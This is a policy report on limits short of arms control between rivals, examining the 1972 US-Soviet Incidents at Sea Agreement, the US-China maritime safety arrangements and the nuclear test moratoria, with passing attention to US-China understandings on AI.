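# Limits on Arms Races Short of Arms Control: Floors on Competition Between Technological Rivals

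## What a floor on competition is and how it differs from arms control

A floor on competition is a minimum standard of conduct, safety or communication that rival states agree to keep while each stays free to build more and better technology. It rules out the most dangerous forms of their competition. The United States and the Soviet Union set one in 1972, when they agreed on rules for warships operating close to each other but did not limit the size of either navy. American officials have spoken of a floor under the rivalry with China since at least 2022, and in 2024 the two countries reached a first understanding of this kind on artificial intelligence. A floor is easier to agree on than a treaty that cuts weapons because it lets the race continue, which is also critics' main complaint.

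### Arms races and formal arms control

In an arms race, states build more or better weapons largely because their rivals are doing the same. The standard explanation is that states have no higher authority to protect them. One state arms for its own safety, its neighbor feels less safe and arms in turn, and both can end up more exposed than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, adds that the cycle speeds up when neither side understands how the other interprets its behavior. Technology with civilian uses can contribute to the cycle too. Ford (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, a US State Department paper, argued that competition over such technology may matter at least as much for great-power peace as the nuclear balance.

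The best-known way to interrupt the cycle is formal arms control, a legally binding agreement that limits the number, type or deployment of weapons. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Such agreements usually come with verification, in which each side checks the other's compliance through satellite photographs, exchanges of data and inspections of its bases. States insist on verification because they fear breakout, a rapid move past the limit that wins an advantage before the rival can respond.

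Governments have wanted different things from arms control treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, and with it a weaker arms industry; stability, by restricting weapons that favor whoever strikes first; and advantage over a rival regarded as dangerous. In Maurer's account, the agreements that succeeded served several of these aims at once. A floor mostly serves stability. Because it neither reduces arms nor locks in a lead over a rival, its domestic political coalition is probably narrower than the one behind a successful treaty.

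### Schelling and Halperin's wider definition

The idea that enemies might cooperate over their weapons without giving them up is much older than the idea of a floor on competition, and the people who developed it called it arms control. Academic specialists adopted the term in the early 1950s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament*, partly because "disarmament" carried utopian expectations. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), says the most widely used definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Schelling and Halperin start from the claim that military relations with a potential enemy are never pure conflict. Both sides have an interest "in the avoidance of a war that neither side wants," in holding down the costs and risks of the arms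 competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

None of this requires a treaty or fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper published in the same year, says that the level of armament might not fall. Schelling (2005) went further in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, arguing that a country could improve its military posture by collaborating with its enemies. This claim was less obvious then than it sounds now. As Jervis points out, even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something. But Schelling and Halperin placed the common interest inside military policy, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest.

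Most floors would count as arms control on this definition, since rules that keep two destroyers from colliding directly help to avoid an unwanted war. Other definitions from the same years draw the line elsewhere. Krepon quotes Robert Bowie, who defined arms control as agreements that regulate some aspect of military capability or potential. That would include a cap on missiles but arguably exclude a rule about how ships maneuver. Donald Brennan's definition included the "utilization" of forces, which would cover the ships. Floors should therefore be contrasted with formal arms control, the binding limits on weapons that most people now picture when they hear the phrase, rather than with arms control as such, because early arms control thinkers had the idea of floors first.

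### Two questions that sort the cases

The limits that rivals have tried differ in whether they restrict conduct or capability, and in whether the parties maintain them by law or by reciprocity.

A limit on conduct restricts how a state uses what it has, such as how its captains steer near a foreign ship or whether a human decides to launch, while a limit on capability restricts what the state has, how much of it and how good it is. A weapons test is an act, but states test mainly to learn whether a weapon works and how to improve it, so a limit on testing is a limit on capability. A limit rests on law when the parties have accepted a legal obligation, and on reciprocity when each side complies because the other does and only for as long as the other does.

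| | Held by law | Held by reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on conduct** | The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement | The 2024 US-China understanding on human control of nuclear use |
| **Limit on capability** | New START | The SALT II ceilings, which both sides observed without ratification |

New START, a US-Russian treaty that capped deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026, is a clear example of formal arms control. SALT II had similar aims but never became binding. In 1981, the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union reciprocated. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, treats this promise as a typical informal commitment. This report calls such a case an informal cap, meaning a limit on weapons, or on the tests that improve them, that states observe although no treaty in force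 binds them to it. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding is a floor that is not legally binding, and neither side gave up any warheads or AI models under it.

The 1972 naval agreement is hard to classify because it is legally binding and has detailed rules but limits no weapons. Sorting by legal form would put it with the treaties. It counts as a floor here because the definition depends on what the parties restrict, and both navies could still build whatever they liked. A floor may or may not be legally binding, while an informal cap by definition is not. Floors and informal caps together can be called limits short of arms control.

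The line between law and reciprocity is also less sharp than the table makes it look. No court enforces treaties between great powers, and Lipson argues that states have to enforce even their binding agreements themselves. On this account, a treaty adds credibility because a government publicly stakes its national reputation on keeping its word. Informality comes in degrees. A signed statement by two presidents carries more weight than an oral assurance between two officials, and a written text leaves less room for argument about what anyone promised. International lawyers treat nearly every explicit promise between states as binding unless the parties say otherwise, so governments that want only a political commitment (a public promise that creates no legal obligation) often have to say so.

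Restraint is not always reciprocal. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of how rivals ease arms races, distinguishes unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, which the declaring state can lift at will. It often begins as unilateral action and becomes a mutual limit only if the rival follows. If each state does what suits it best regardless of the other, the result can look orderly, but Lipson would not call it cooperation, since neither side has taken the risk of relying on the other. For example, a government that declines to build a weapon it never wanted is not observing a limit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a state is holding back, so the durability of an understanding is weaker evidence of success than it first appears. A limit may last because it works or because nobody had a reason to break it.

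Confidence-building measures and incident channels often accompany a floor. A confidence-building measure, such as advance notice of a missile launch, makes a rival's actions easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. An incident channel is an agreed line for warning or questioning the other side when something goes wrong. A working channel can itself be a floor on communication, provided both sides have committed to answering it.

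### How "floor" and "guardrails" entered US policy

The terms "floor" and "guardrails" come from recent American debates about China, where the idea appeared before the words. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan published *Competition Without Catastrophe* (Campbell and Sullivan 2019) when Washington had largely given up on engagement, the decades-long policy of drawing China into closer economic and diplomatic ties in the hope of changing it. They warned against a new illusion, that competition would make China capitulate or collapse where engagement had failed to transform it. They argued that the two countries would have to live with each other as major powers, and that competition was "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved." They used neither term, but they called for agreements in every military domain at least as formal and detailed as the 1972 naval agreement, and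 for more channels to clarify intentions during an incident. Their model was thus a binding agreement on conduct, which is stricter than much of what was later called a floor.

The term "guardrails" appears in the work of Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia. In *Short of War*, Rudd (2021) argued that growing tension between the two countries was inevitable but need not lead to war. To prevent war, he proposed a joint framework called "managed strategic competition." A later Foreign Affairs essay, *Rivals Within Reason?*, describes the alternative to such a framework as a process of push and shove, led mostly by the two militaries, in the hope that on any given day nobody pushes too far. The essay also distinguishes stabilization from normalization, since guardrails would not restore the old economic and political engagement and their advocates did not expect them to.

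By then Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser and Campbell his senior official for Asia, and the administration used both metaphors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in its history of Biden's China policy, dates the building of a "floor" to the meeting between Biden and Xi in Bali in November 2022. The effort soon faltered. In February 2023 an alleged Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, and in March, Bloomberg's *Biden's Asia Adviser Says There Are Still No Safeguards in U.S.-China Relations* (2023) reported that Campbell had admitted the effort had not yet succeeded. When Secretary of State Antony Blinken went to Beijing that June, both governments agreed again on the need for a floor. The Los Angeles Times column *Blinken tried to build a floor under U.S.-China relations* (2023) judged the result patched but shaky, and counted more frequent meetings among the gains.

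Chinese officials disliked the concept. Zhao (2023), in *US actions pushing 'guardrails' off track*, an article in the state-run China Daily, described it as a way to avoid conflict while intensifying competition, and reported that Beijing found this increasingly untenable. The description of American policy is roughly accurate, since the United States always intended to keep competing. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters in Lima, near the end of Biden's term, that the president had worked to manage the competition so that it would not veer into conflict.

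The words changed again under Donald Trump. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability." Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House stressed trade and the new boards for handling trade disputes. Chinese officials spoke of keeping competition within proper limits and respecting China's core interests, especially Taiwan, which the American fact sheet did not mention. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Sullivan, now out of office, still wanted a "floor of stability" as part of a strategy for gaining the technological lead.

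None of this has produced a standard definition. Officials mostly meant a floor under the relationship as a whole, and they could say it was in place or broken depending on how relations had gone recently. The definition here is narrower because it requires a standard specific enough for a state to breach. A promise of regular meetings, or a shared phrase like "strategic stability," does not qualify unless it commits someone to do or refrain from something. The definition is also wider because it applies to any pair of rivals, including those who did not use the word "floor," such as the US and Soviet negotiators of 1972.

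### Why rivals stop short of a treaty

Informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation, and Lipson gives four reasons why governments choose them: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to be able to change the terms later or renounce them, and to move fast. Avoiding ratification matters a great deal in the United States, where a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Being able to change the terms also means that negotiators do not have to foresee every circumstance in which an agreement might apply.

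This last advantage grows when the technology moves quickly. Ford argued that the Cold War method of defining a type of weapon and then limiting its possession suits emerging technologies poorly, above all in cyberspace and outer space. Software has no obvious equivalent of a missile silo that a satellite can count. In Just Security's *The Future of Arms Control*, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control similarly concludes that new binding treaties are unlikely with Congress in gridlock and technology changing fast, and that political agreements may be the best available way to manage the risks, even if some are harder to enforce.

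States that stop short of a treaty can also keep more of their secrets. Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat writing for the Stimson Center, explains that China's defense posture depends in large part on ambiguity about what its forces can do and how they would respond, especially over Taiwan. Chinese leaders worry that greater transparency would invite riskier American behavior. Inspections would be a serious drawback for such a state. A rule about conduct in the open may not need them, because a captain knows at once when another vessel cuts off the ship. Breakout, the sudden abandonment of agreed limits, also matters less, because a navy gains little lasting advantage by resuming dangerous maneuvers, while secretly building three hundred extra missiles changes the military balance.

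Not every floor has that convenience. Suppose two rivals agree to run certain safety tests on an AI model before they put it to military use. A laboratory could save time by skipping the tests, and nobody outside would see. Such a floor poses the same verification problem as a weapons treaty but has no inspectors, so it should not be expected to work as smoothly as a rule of the sea.

The flexibility and quiet that make informal agreements useful also have drawbacks. A government that can easily revise its promise can also easily drop it, and its rival knows this. Just Security's list of successful non-binding arrangements includes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, with the qualification "prior to U.S. withdrawal." Quiet agreement also conceals how much support a policy has at home. Lipson notes that a ratification debate, for all the trouble it causes, can bring together the officials and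 private groups who will later defend the agreement. Without one, even the government making the promise may be unsure of its own position. After the State Department's 1981 statement on SALT II, officials in the Reagan administration argued for another year before the president publicly backed it.

### Does a floor legitimize the race above it?

Lipson records that Ronald Reagan told a press conference in May 1982 that SALT II "simply legitimizes an arms race." Reagan was criticizing a cap on weapons, but the criticism applies with more force to a floor, which is not meant to limit them. Two governments that agree on how to race safely have in effect agreed that racing is acceptable, and they can point to the agreement when anyone asks for reductions.

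A floor also raises a strategic worry that does not depend on appearances. If rivals feel safe from the worst outcome, they may take more risks short of it. Ford observes that a nuclear standoff has not prevented recurring clashes between India and Pakistan, and that a rising power, by which he meant China, can use stability to gather strength for a later challenge. Campbell and Sullivan report that Chinese leaders have had a similar fear that crisis communication would embolden American forces to act with impunity.

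Jervis offers a partial answer, drawn from nuclear strategy. Even a limited clash carries some chance of escalating to all-out war, and that chance keeps both sides careful. This is less reassuring for floors than for nuclear deterrence. If rivals are careful because they fear losing control, a hotline or a code of conduct that reduces the fear may also make them less careful. It is an empirical question whether the accidents such measures prevent outweigh the risks they encourage, and the answer could well differ between ships at sea and software.

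The usual reply is that the race would go on anyway. Sullivan has no doubt that the United States and China will keep pushing the limits of AI, and argues that competition without regard for risk could end in dangerous proliferation or loss of control. If he is right, a floor has no downside, because without one the same race would go on with more accidents. Reagan's conduct lends this reply some support. Within three weeks of denouncing SALT II, he declared that the United States would not undercut it, so he evidently preferred a limit he disliked to none.

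The reply assumes, though, that no stricter agreement was within reach. That was true for the warships of 1972, since nobody was about to scrap two navies to prevent collisions. The reply is weak where a floor took the place of a stricter agreement that the rivals could have reached. Maurer finds that advocates of disarmament often accept partial measures if they can see them as steps toward something larger, while advocates of stability tend to see partial measures as missed opportunities. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, people dispute whether a stricter agreement is out of reach, and some want the leading states to slow the race jointly. An agreed floor could give the two governments practice at keeping promises to each other, or it could give them a reason not to seek a stricter agreement.

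## Rules for warships and aircraft: the 1972 US-Soviet agreement and its US-China successors

By the mid-1960s, the Soviet navy was challenging American ships and aircraft around the world, and both sides took serious risks. Captains steered at each other to see who would turn first, or deliberately bumped hulls. Pilots flew low over decks, and crews staged mock attacks by aiming their weapons at passing ships. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes at the US carrier Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) also describes Soviet warships colliding with the US destroyer Walker, which was trying to keep them from disrupting another carrier's flights.

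In the 1940s and 1950s, most clashes happened in the air, when American planes gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes across it. By one count, the United States lost more than 200 airmen this way. Redden and Saunders (2012) argue in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a US National Defense University study, that escalation became more likely when the contest moved to sea. Encounters in the air involved a few planes in known places, with pilots under constant orders from the ground, but a collision at sea could draw in nearby ships faster than leaders on either side could control.

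The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. The Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, after its navy had held an exercise with more than 200 vessels and harassment was rising again. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main motive for accepting. A Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity and skill to operate near the Americans. By then, Soviet ships and planes were also spying off American coasts, where they were as exposed to harassment as their American counterparts. Détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the early 1970s, also helped. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from public political attention.

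### What the two navies agreed

US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972. Pedrozo and FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, both summarize its rules. The main ones are:

- Ships stay well clear of each other to avoid collisions. They do not hinder the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
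- Surveillance ships keep a safe distance and do not embarrass or endanger the ships they are watching.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution. They do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

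The governments that agreed to these rules expected spying to continue. A Soviet intelligence ship could follow an American carrier for weeks, as long as it kept out of the way. Crews could see breaches for themselves, and their navy complained through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Delegations from both navies met every year to review incidents.

The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, sees the demand as an attempt to win concessions on where American forces could operate. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the two sides settled for general rules of conduct and promised to return to the question. A fixed distance would have been easier to check than the rule to stay "well clear," which leaves a lot to the captain's judgment. But it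 would also have barred each navy from a moving zone around every ship of the other, and surveillance often depends on getting close.

At the first annual review, in May 1973, the two sides added a protocol in which each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The protocol had no rules for how merchant crews should behave around warships, and that gap later became a problem in the waters off China.

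### What the agreement left free

The American delegation went to that first review to stop the games of chicken, and its leader, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, told members to take no interest in Soviet secrets. "I don't give a damn if they were building seventeen aircraft carriers," he said, according to the naval historian David Winkler (2016) in *Trust Began with a Lie*.

The Soviet fleet grew through the 1970s while the American one shrank. Coletta, in *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo*, estimates that US naval power fell by almost half between 1967 and 1977. The Reagan administration expanded the fleet again in the 1980s. These changes did not violate the agreement or result from it. Smith reports that the negotiators also left out encounters between submerged submarines, at American insistence, so the agreement set no floor for a part of the naval contest closely tied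 to nuclear war.

The agreement may still have influenced the arms race indirectly. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation whom Winkler quotes, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. That status could help it compete for money. Pedrozo raises the same point against a similar agreement with China, warning that the prestige might win China's navy a larger share of the defense budget. Neither effect is easy to measure, but through them a floor could intensify the competition it still allows.

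### Evidence that it worked

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. The figures come second-hand from Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, and Pedrozo does not say what counted as an incident. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a notice of Winkler's book on the subject, the book lists some 250 adversarial encounters between 1945 and 1972, or about nine a year, so the count of 100 a year presumably includes many smaller episodes.

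The timing also makes it harder to credit the agreement with the fall in incidents after 1972. Redden and Saunders note that maritime incidents dropped sharply in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, when there was no agreement, then rose again in 1970. The later fall could partly have been another such swing, and US-Soviet relations were improving anyway.

In *What Two Russian Jets Can Teach Us about the South China Sea*, the maritime analyst Steven Stashwick (2016) denies that there was a lasting fall in incidents. He says the two navies had about as many serious incidents in the twenty years after 1972 as in the twenty years before, but gives no source for the data. Even if he is right, the comparison probably understates the agreement's effect. The Soviet navy was still mostly a coastal force in the 1950s, so the two fleets met much less often in the earlier period. The same number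 of incidents over many more encounters would be an improvement. A rate per encounter would settle the matter, but none of these accounts gives one.

Testimony about particular practices is more persuasive than the totals. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes a 1983 news conference at which John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped." The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman had little reason to flatter the Soviet navy, since he was building up the US fleet to confront the Soviet Union.

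### How the rules and reviews fared in crises

The agreement was less than 18 months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, each side supporting its allies. Pedrozo says no serious incidents occurred between them and partly credits the agreement. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's dissertation, calls the war the first major test the agreement passed.

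Soviet sources make the agreement look less successful. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov 2004) draws on the journal of a Soviet captain who served on the squadron's staff. On October 19, the American commander sent his Soviet counterpart a semaphore message asking him to respect the agreement and stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships. The Soviet staff thought American jets and helicopters were breaking the rules just as badly. After the State Department also complained, Moscow ordered the squadron to comply more closely, but the improvement did not last. On October 26, the Soviets began intense anti-carrier exercises against the American fleet, which are hard to reconcile with a ban on simulated attacks. The CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* judged the two forces' offensive weapons very closely matched. When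 forces are that evenly matched, a convincing mock attack is about the most dangerous thing a crew can do. The agreement gave the Americans specific rules to cite, but it did not stop the Soviets from threatening the carriers once their government wanted to.

The annual reviews did better. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the review scheduled for May 12 in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then claim a breach and demand a renegotiation, and that the review was the proper place to raise violations. The American delegation went, though it declined the more lavish entertainment. Winkler writes that the Soviet delegates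 kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels working at the crash site. The US Pacific Fleet commander later summarized the American protest as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review, the Soviets made a special effort to restore confidence. By then, according to *Cold War at sea*, the two militaries had no direct contacts except those under the agreement.

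The worst later collision came in February 1988, when two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed the American warships Yorktown and Caron off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its territorial sea. The Americans had sailed there to contest a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to enter. The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas. Eighteen months later, the Soviet Union accepted the American position in a joint statement on the right of innocent passage.

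The arrangement has outlived the Soviet Union. Twelve NATO members in all signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Compliance has been uneven. In April 2016, Russian jets flew within thirty feet of the American destroyer Donald Cook, breaking several of the rules for pilots. But the yearly meetings continued, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

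### The US-China arrangements

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up meetings about safety at sea and in the air but contained no detailed rules for captains or pilots, so it did not by itself set a floor on competition. Redden and Saunders say that the Americans hoped to work out procedures for encounters, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

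On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. Most military contacts stopped for more than a year, though officials discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement at a special meeting in Guam that September. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships, directed by three Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the sonar cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable, then stopped in front of it and forced it to halt.

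In November 2014, the US and Chinese defense ministries agreed on detailed rules in two memoranda, a form that governments generally use for political commitments. One covered notice of major military activities, and the other covered safe behavior when ships and aircraft meet. An annex on encounters between aircraft followed in 2015. Dangerous flying continued, and in October 2023 the US Defense Department said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

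The meetings were also vulnerable to political disputes. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing canceled the maritime consultations along with other military talks. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication in November 2023, and the maritime consultations resumed in spring 2024. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two militaries met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, and reviewed how they had applied the encounter rules that year. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) adds that they agreed on an agenda for 2027.

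### Do safety rules encourage unwelcome surveillance?

Most American surveillance of China takes place over or in its exclusive economic zone, the band of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state has special rights over resources. Beijing regards it as hostile and illegal. Redden and Saunders, who reconstruct the Chinese reasoning from official statements and patterns of behavior, conclude that China harasses American ships and planes to make their missions more difficult and risky. Chinese officers believe that the United States worries more about losing people, so the chance of an accident puts pressure on Washington. One told American counterparts that the Chinese cared about their people's safety, "but we care about national security more."

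If China's aim is to discourage American surveillance flights, a safety rule works against it. The rule removes the danger that might discourage the flights but doesn't limit them, so the United States gets safer surveillance and gives up nothing. Redden and Saunders compare the Chinese tactic to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." A state that relies on such a threat has a reason to keep encounters somewhat dangerous.

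American officials reply that the surveillance is lawful because a coastal state's rights in the zone cover resources, not foreign military activity. They also argue that watching a fast-growing and secretive military reduces the risk of misjudging it. Redden and Saunders add that China claims a freedom it denies to others, since it surveys the seabed in Japan's zone.

The evidence favors the Americans on whether the Chinese tactic works, which is a separate question from the legal dispute. The United States resumed surveillance flights off China in May 2001, within weeks of the EP-3 collision. Pedrozo complains that Washington kept a carrier out of the Yellow Sea in 2010 after Beijing objected, but if so, Washington was responding to a diplomatic protest rather than a near miss. If the flights will continue whatever happens, China loses little by accepting a safety rule and may save its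 own pilots. Some in China seem to accept at least part of this. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an unnamed Chinese military expert says that regular talks could reduce miscalculation and friction.

Stashwick raises a different worry, that safety agreements encourage harassment. On this account, the 1972 agreement let both navies keep behaving dangerously to make political points, because each was confident that the other was not trying to start a war. That may be true of some stunts, such as the flights over the Donald Cook, but it fits less well with Lehman's account, in which both navies gave up particular practices after complaints. The Soviets also benefited from safer surveillance, because they were running the same kind of missions against the Americans and the rules protected their crews as well.

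### Why the US-China record is weaker

That symmetry was largely missing in the Chinese case. In 2012, Pedrozo counted 102 American surface warships against 75 Chinese ones, and eleven American carriers against none. China also had little ability to watch American forces far from its own coast, so it gained much less from a rule protecting surveillance. Redden and Saunders expected some of this to change over the next ten to fifteen years as the Chinese navy grew. It now has more ships than the American navy, but risky intercepts surged about a decade into that period, so a bigger fleet was evidently not enough. Chinese leaders might see more value in the rules if their own ships and planes routinely patrolled off American coasts.

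Whether the waters were disputed explains more, because the same two militaries have behaved differently depending on where they met. Redden and Saunders describe American and Chinese ships fighting piracy in the Gulf of Aden as cooperative and professional, while dangerous encounters clustered in and near China's economic zone. Similarly, a US-Soviet ramming happened in waters whose legal status the two governments disputed, at a time when their navies mostly behaved correctly on the high seas. The shared purpose of the piracy patrols surely helped. Still, crews seem to follow safety rules where their governments accept each other's presence, and to break them where one government wants the other to leave.

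Much of the harassment in such waters also came from vessels outside the navy. Pedrozo says China's civilian maritime agencies did most of it between 2005 and 2009, with cargo ships and fishing trawlers taking over in 2009. An agreement between navies would not have bound any of them. Chinese fighter pilots intercepted American planes more safely in the decade after the EP-3 collision, before any detailed bilateral rules existed. The surge after 2021 came with such rules in place, so the rules cannot explain much of the change.

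Political control of the talks explains their interruptions better than it explains the incidents, since the surge in intercepts began while the meetings were still being held. In 1980, American officials were angry enough to consider postponing a review, but their lawyer could argue for keeping the date because the agreement was binding. Chinese officials have instead treated good political relations as a precondition for discussing difficult military problems. According to the Chinese navy's statement on the Shanghai session, its first purpose was to carry out the consensus between the two heads of state. When that consensus broke down over Taiwan in 2022, the maritime talks stopped. A US-China channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

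## Nuclear test moratoria, 1958 to 2026

Unlike the rules for warships, a halt to nuclear testing indirectly restricts what states can build. A government can still make as many warheads as it likes from proven designs, but its warheads improve more slowly because it cannot test new designs. The nuclear powers have tried this informal cap twice, from 1958 to 1961 and again since the early 1990s.

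In early 1958, a US government panel studied the effects of a halt in nuclear testing, and the State Department published its findings as the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*. The panel expected the United States to have tested warhead designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of that year. The heavy warheads were already close to the highest practical yield, or explosive power, for their weight. The light thermonuclear warheads needed for the Polaris submarine missile and future missile defenses still required much more development. Developing one would probably require a test at about a quarter of its full yield. Without more tests, engineers could still make certain small warheads by using more uranium or plutonium in each, or build bigger missiles to carry heavier warheads. The panel disagreed on whether a halt would leave the United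 States better or worse off militarily.

President Dwight Eisenhower played down the restriction, saying in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) that a halt in testing was "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament or a limitation of armament." The halt did not limit the number of weapons, but the Pentagon and the Soviet military both pressed to resume testing, which they would have had little reason to do if the halt had not restricted them.

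### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From 1953 to 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Fallout from a 1954 American test reached a Japanese fishing boat and probably contributed to the death of a crew member. Public alarm grew, and at the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally.

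Eisenhower first wanted to know whether secret tests could be detected. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations unless the Soviet Union resumed its tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then hurried through more tests in September and October.

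The Americans and British stopped testing on October 31, when the talks opened, but the Soviet Union kept testing into November. On November 7, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but that it would continue the suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too. The halt survived its first breach, days after it began, because the United States chose not to resume testing in response.

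The three governments never signed a common text, and their promises came to differ. In August 1959, the United States and Britain extended their halt to the end of the year. *Time* reported that Moscow responded by promising not to test until another country did. On December 29, with the talks stalled, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance.

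France, which was not part of the talks, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet officials objected that a member of NATO was testing while they were not. On the wording that Time reported, the first French explosion already freed the Soviet Union to test, but it waited another year and a half, which suggests that the French tests were more of an excuse than a cause. They did expose a weakness in the halt, which bound three countries while a fourth, allied to two of them, was learning how to build a bomb.

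In the spring of 1960, the negotiators came close to replacing the moratorium with a treaty. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. The number of inspections and the length of the new moratorium remained open, and the leaders were due to discuss them in Paris in May. But on May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of an agreement.

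The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume testing, and exploded the first device on September 1. By October 11, Kennedy had told reporters of more than 20 Soviet explosions in the atmosphere. According to N.Z. Press Association's *RUSSIAN A-TESTS*, his officials had announced only 19, to avoid revealing how they detected the tests. On October 30, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, which yielded about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. By later counts, it carried out nearly 60 tests that year. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

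### Secret preparation and American readiness

The events of 1961 are usually taken to show that the Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing while the United States let its own readiness lapse. The claim about Soviet preparation is largely right. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate dated September 7, judged that work at the test sites had been under way "for many months." Dozens of explosions would probably have taken at least that long to organize.

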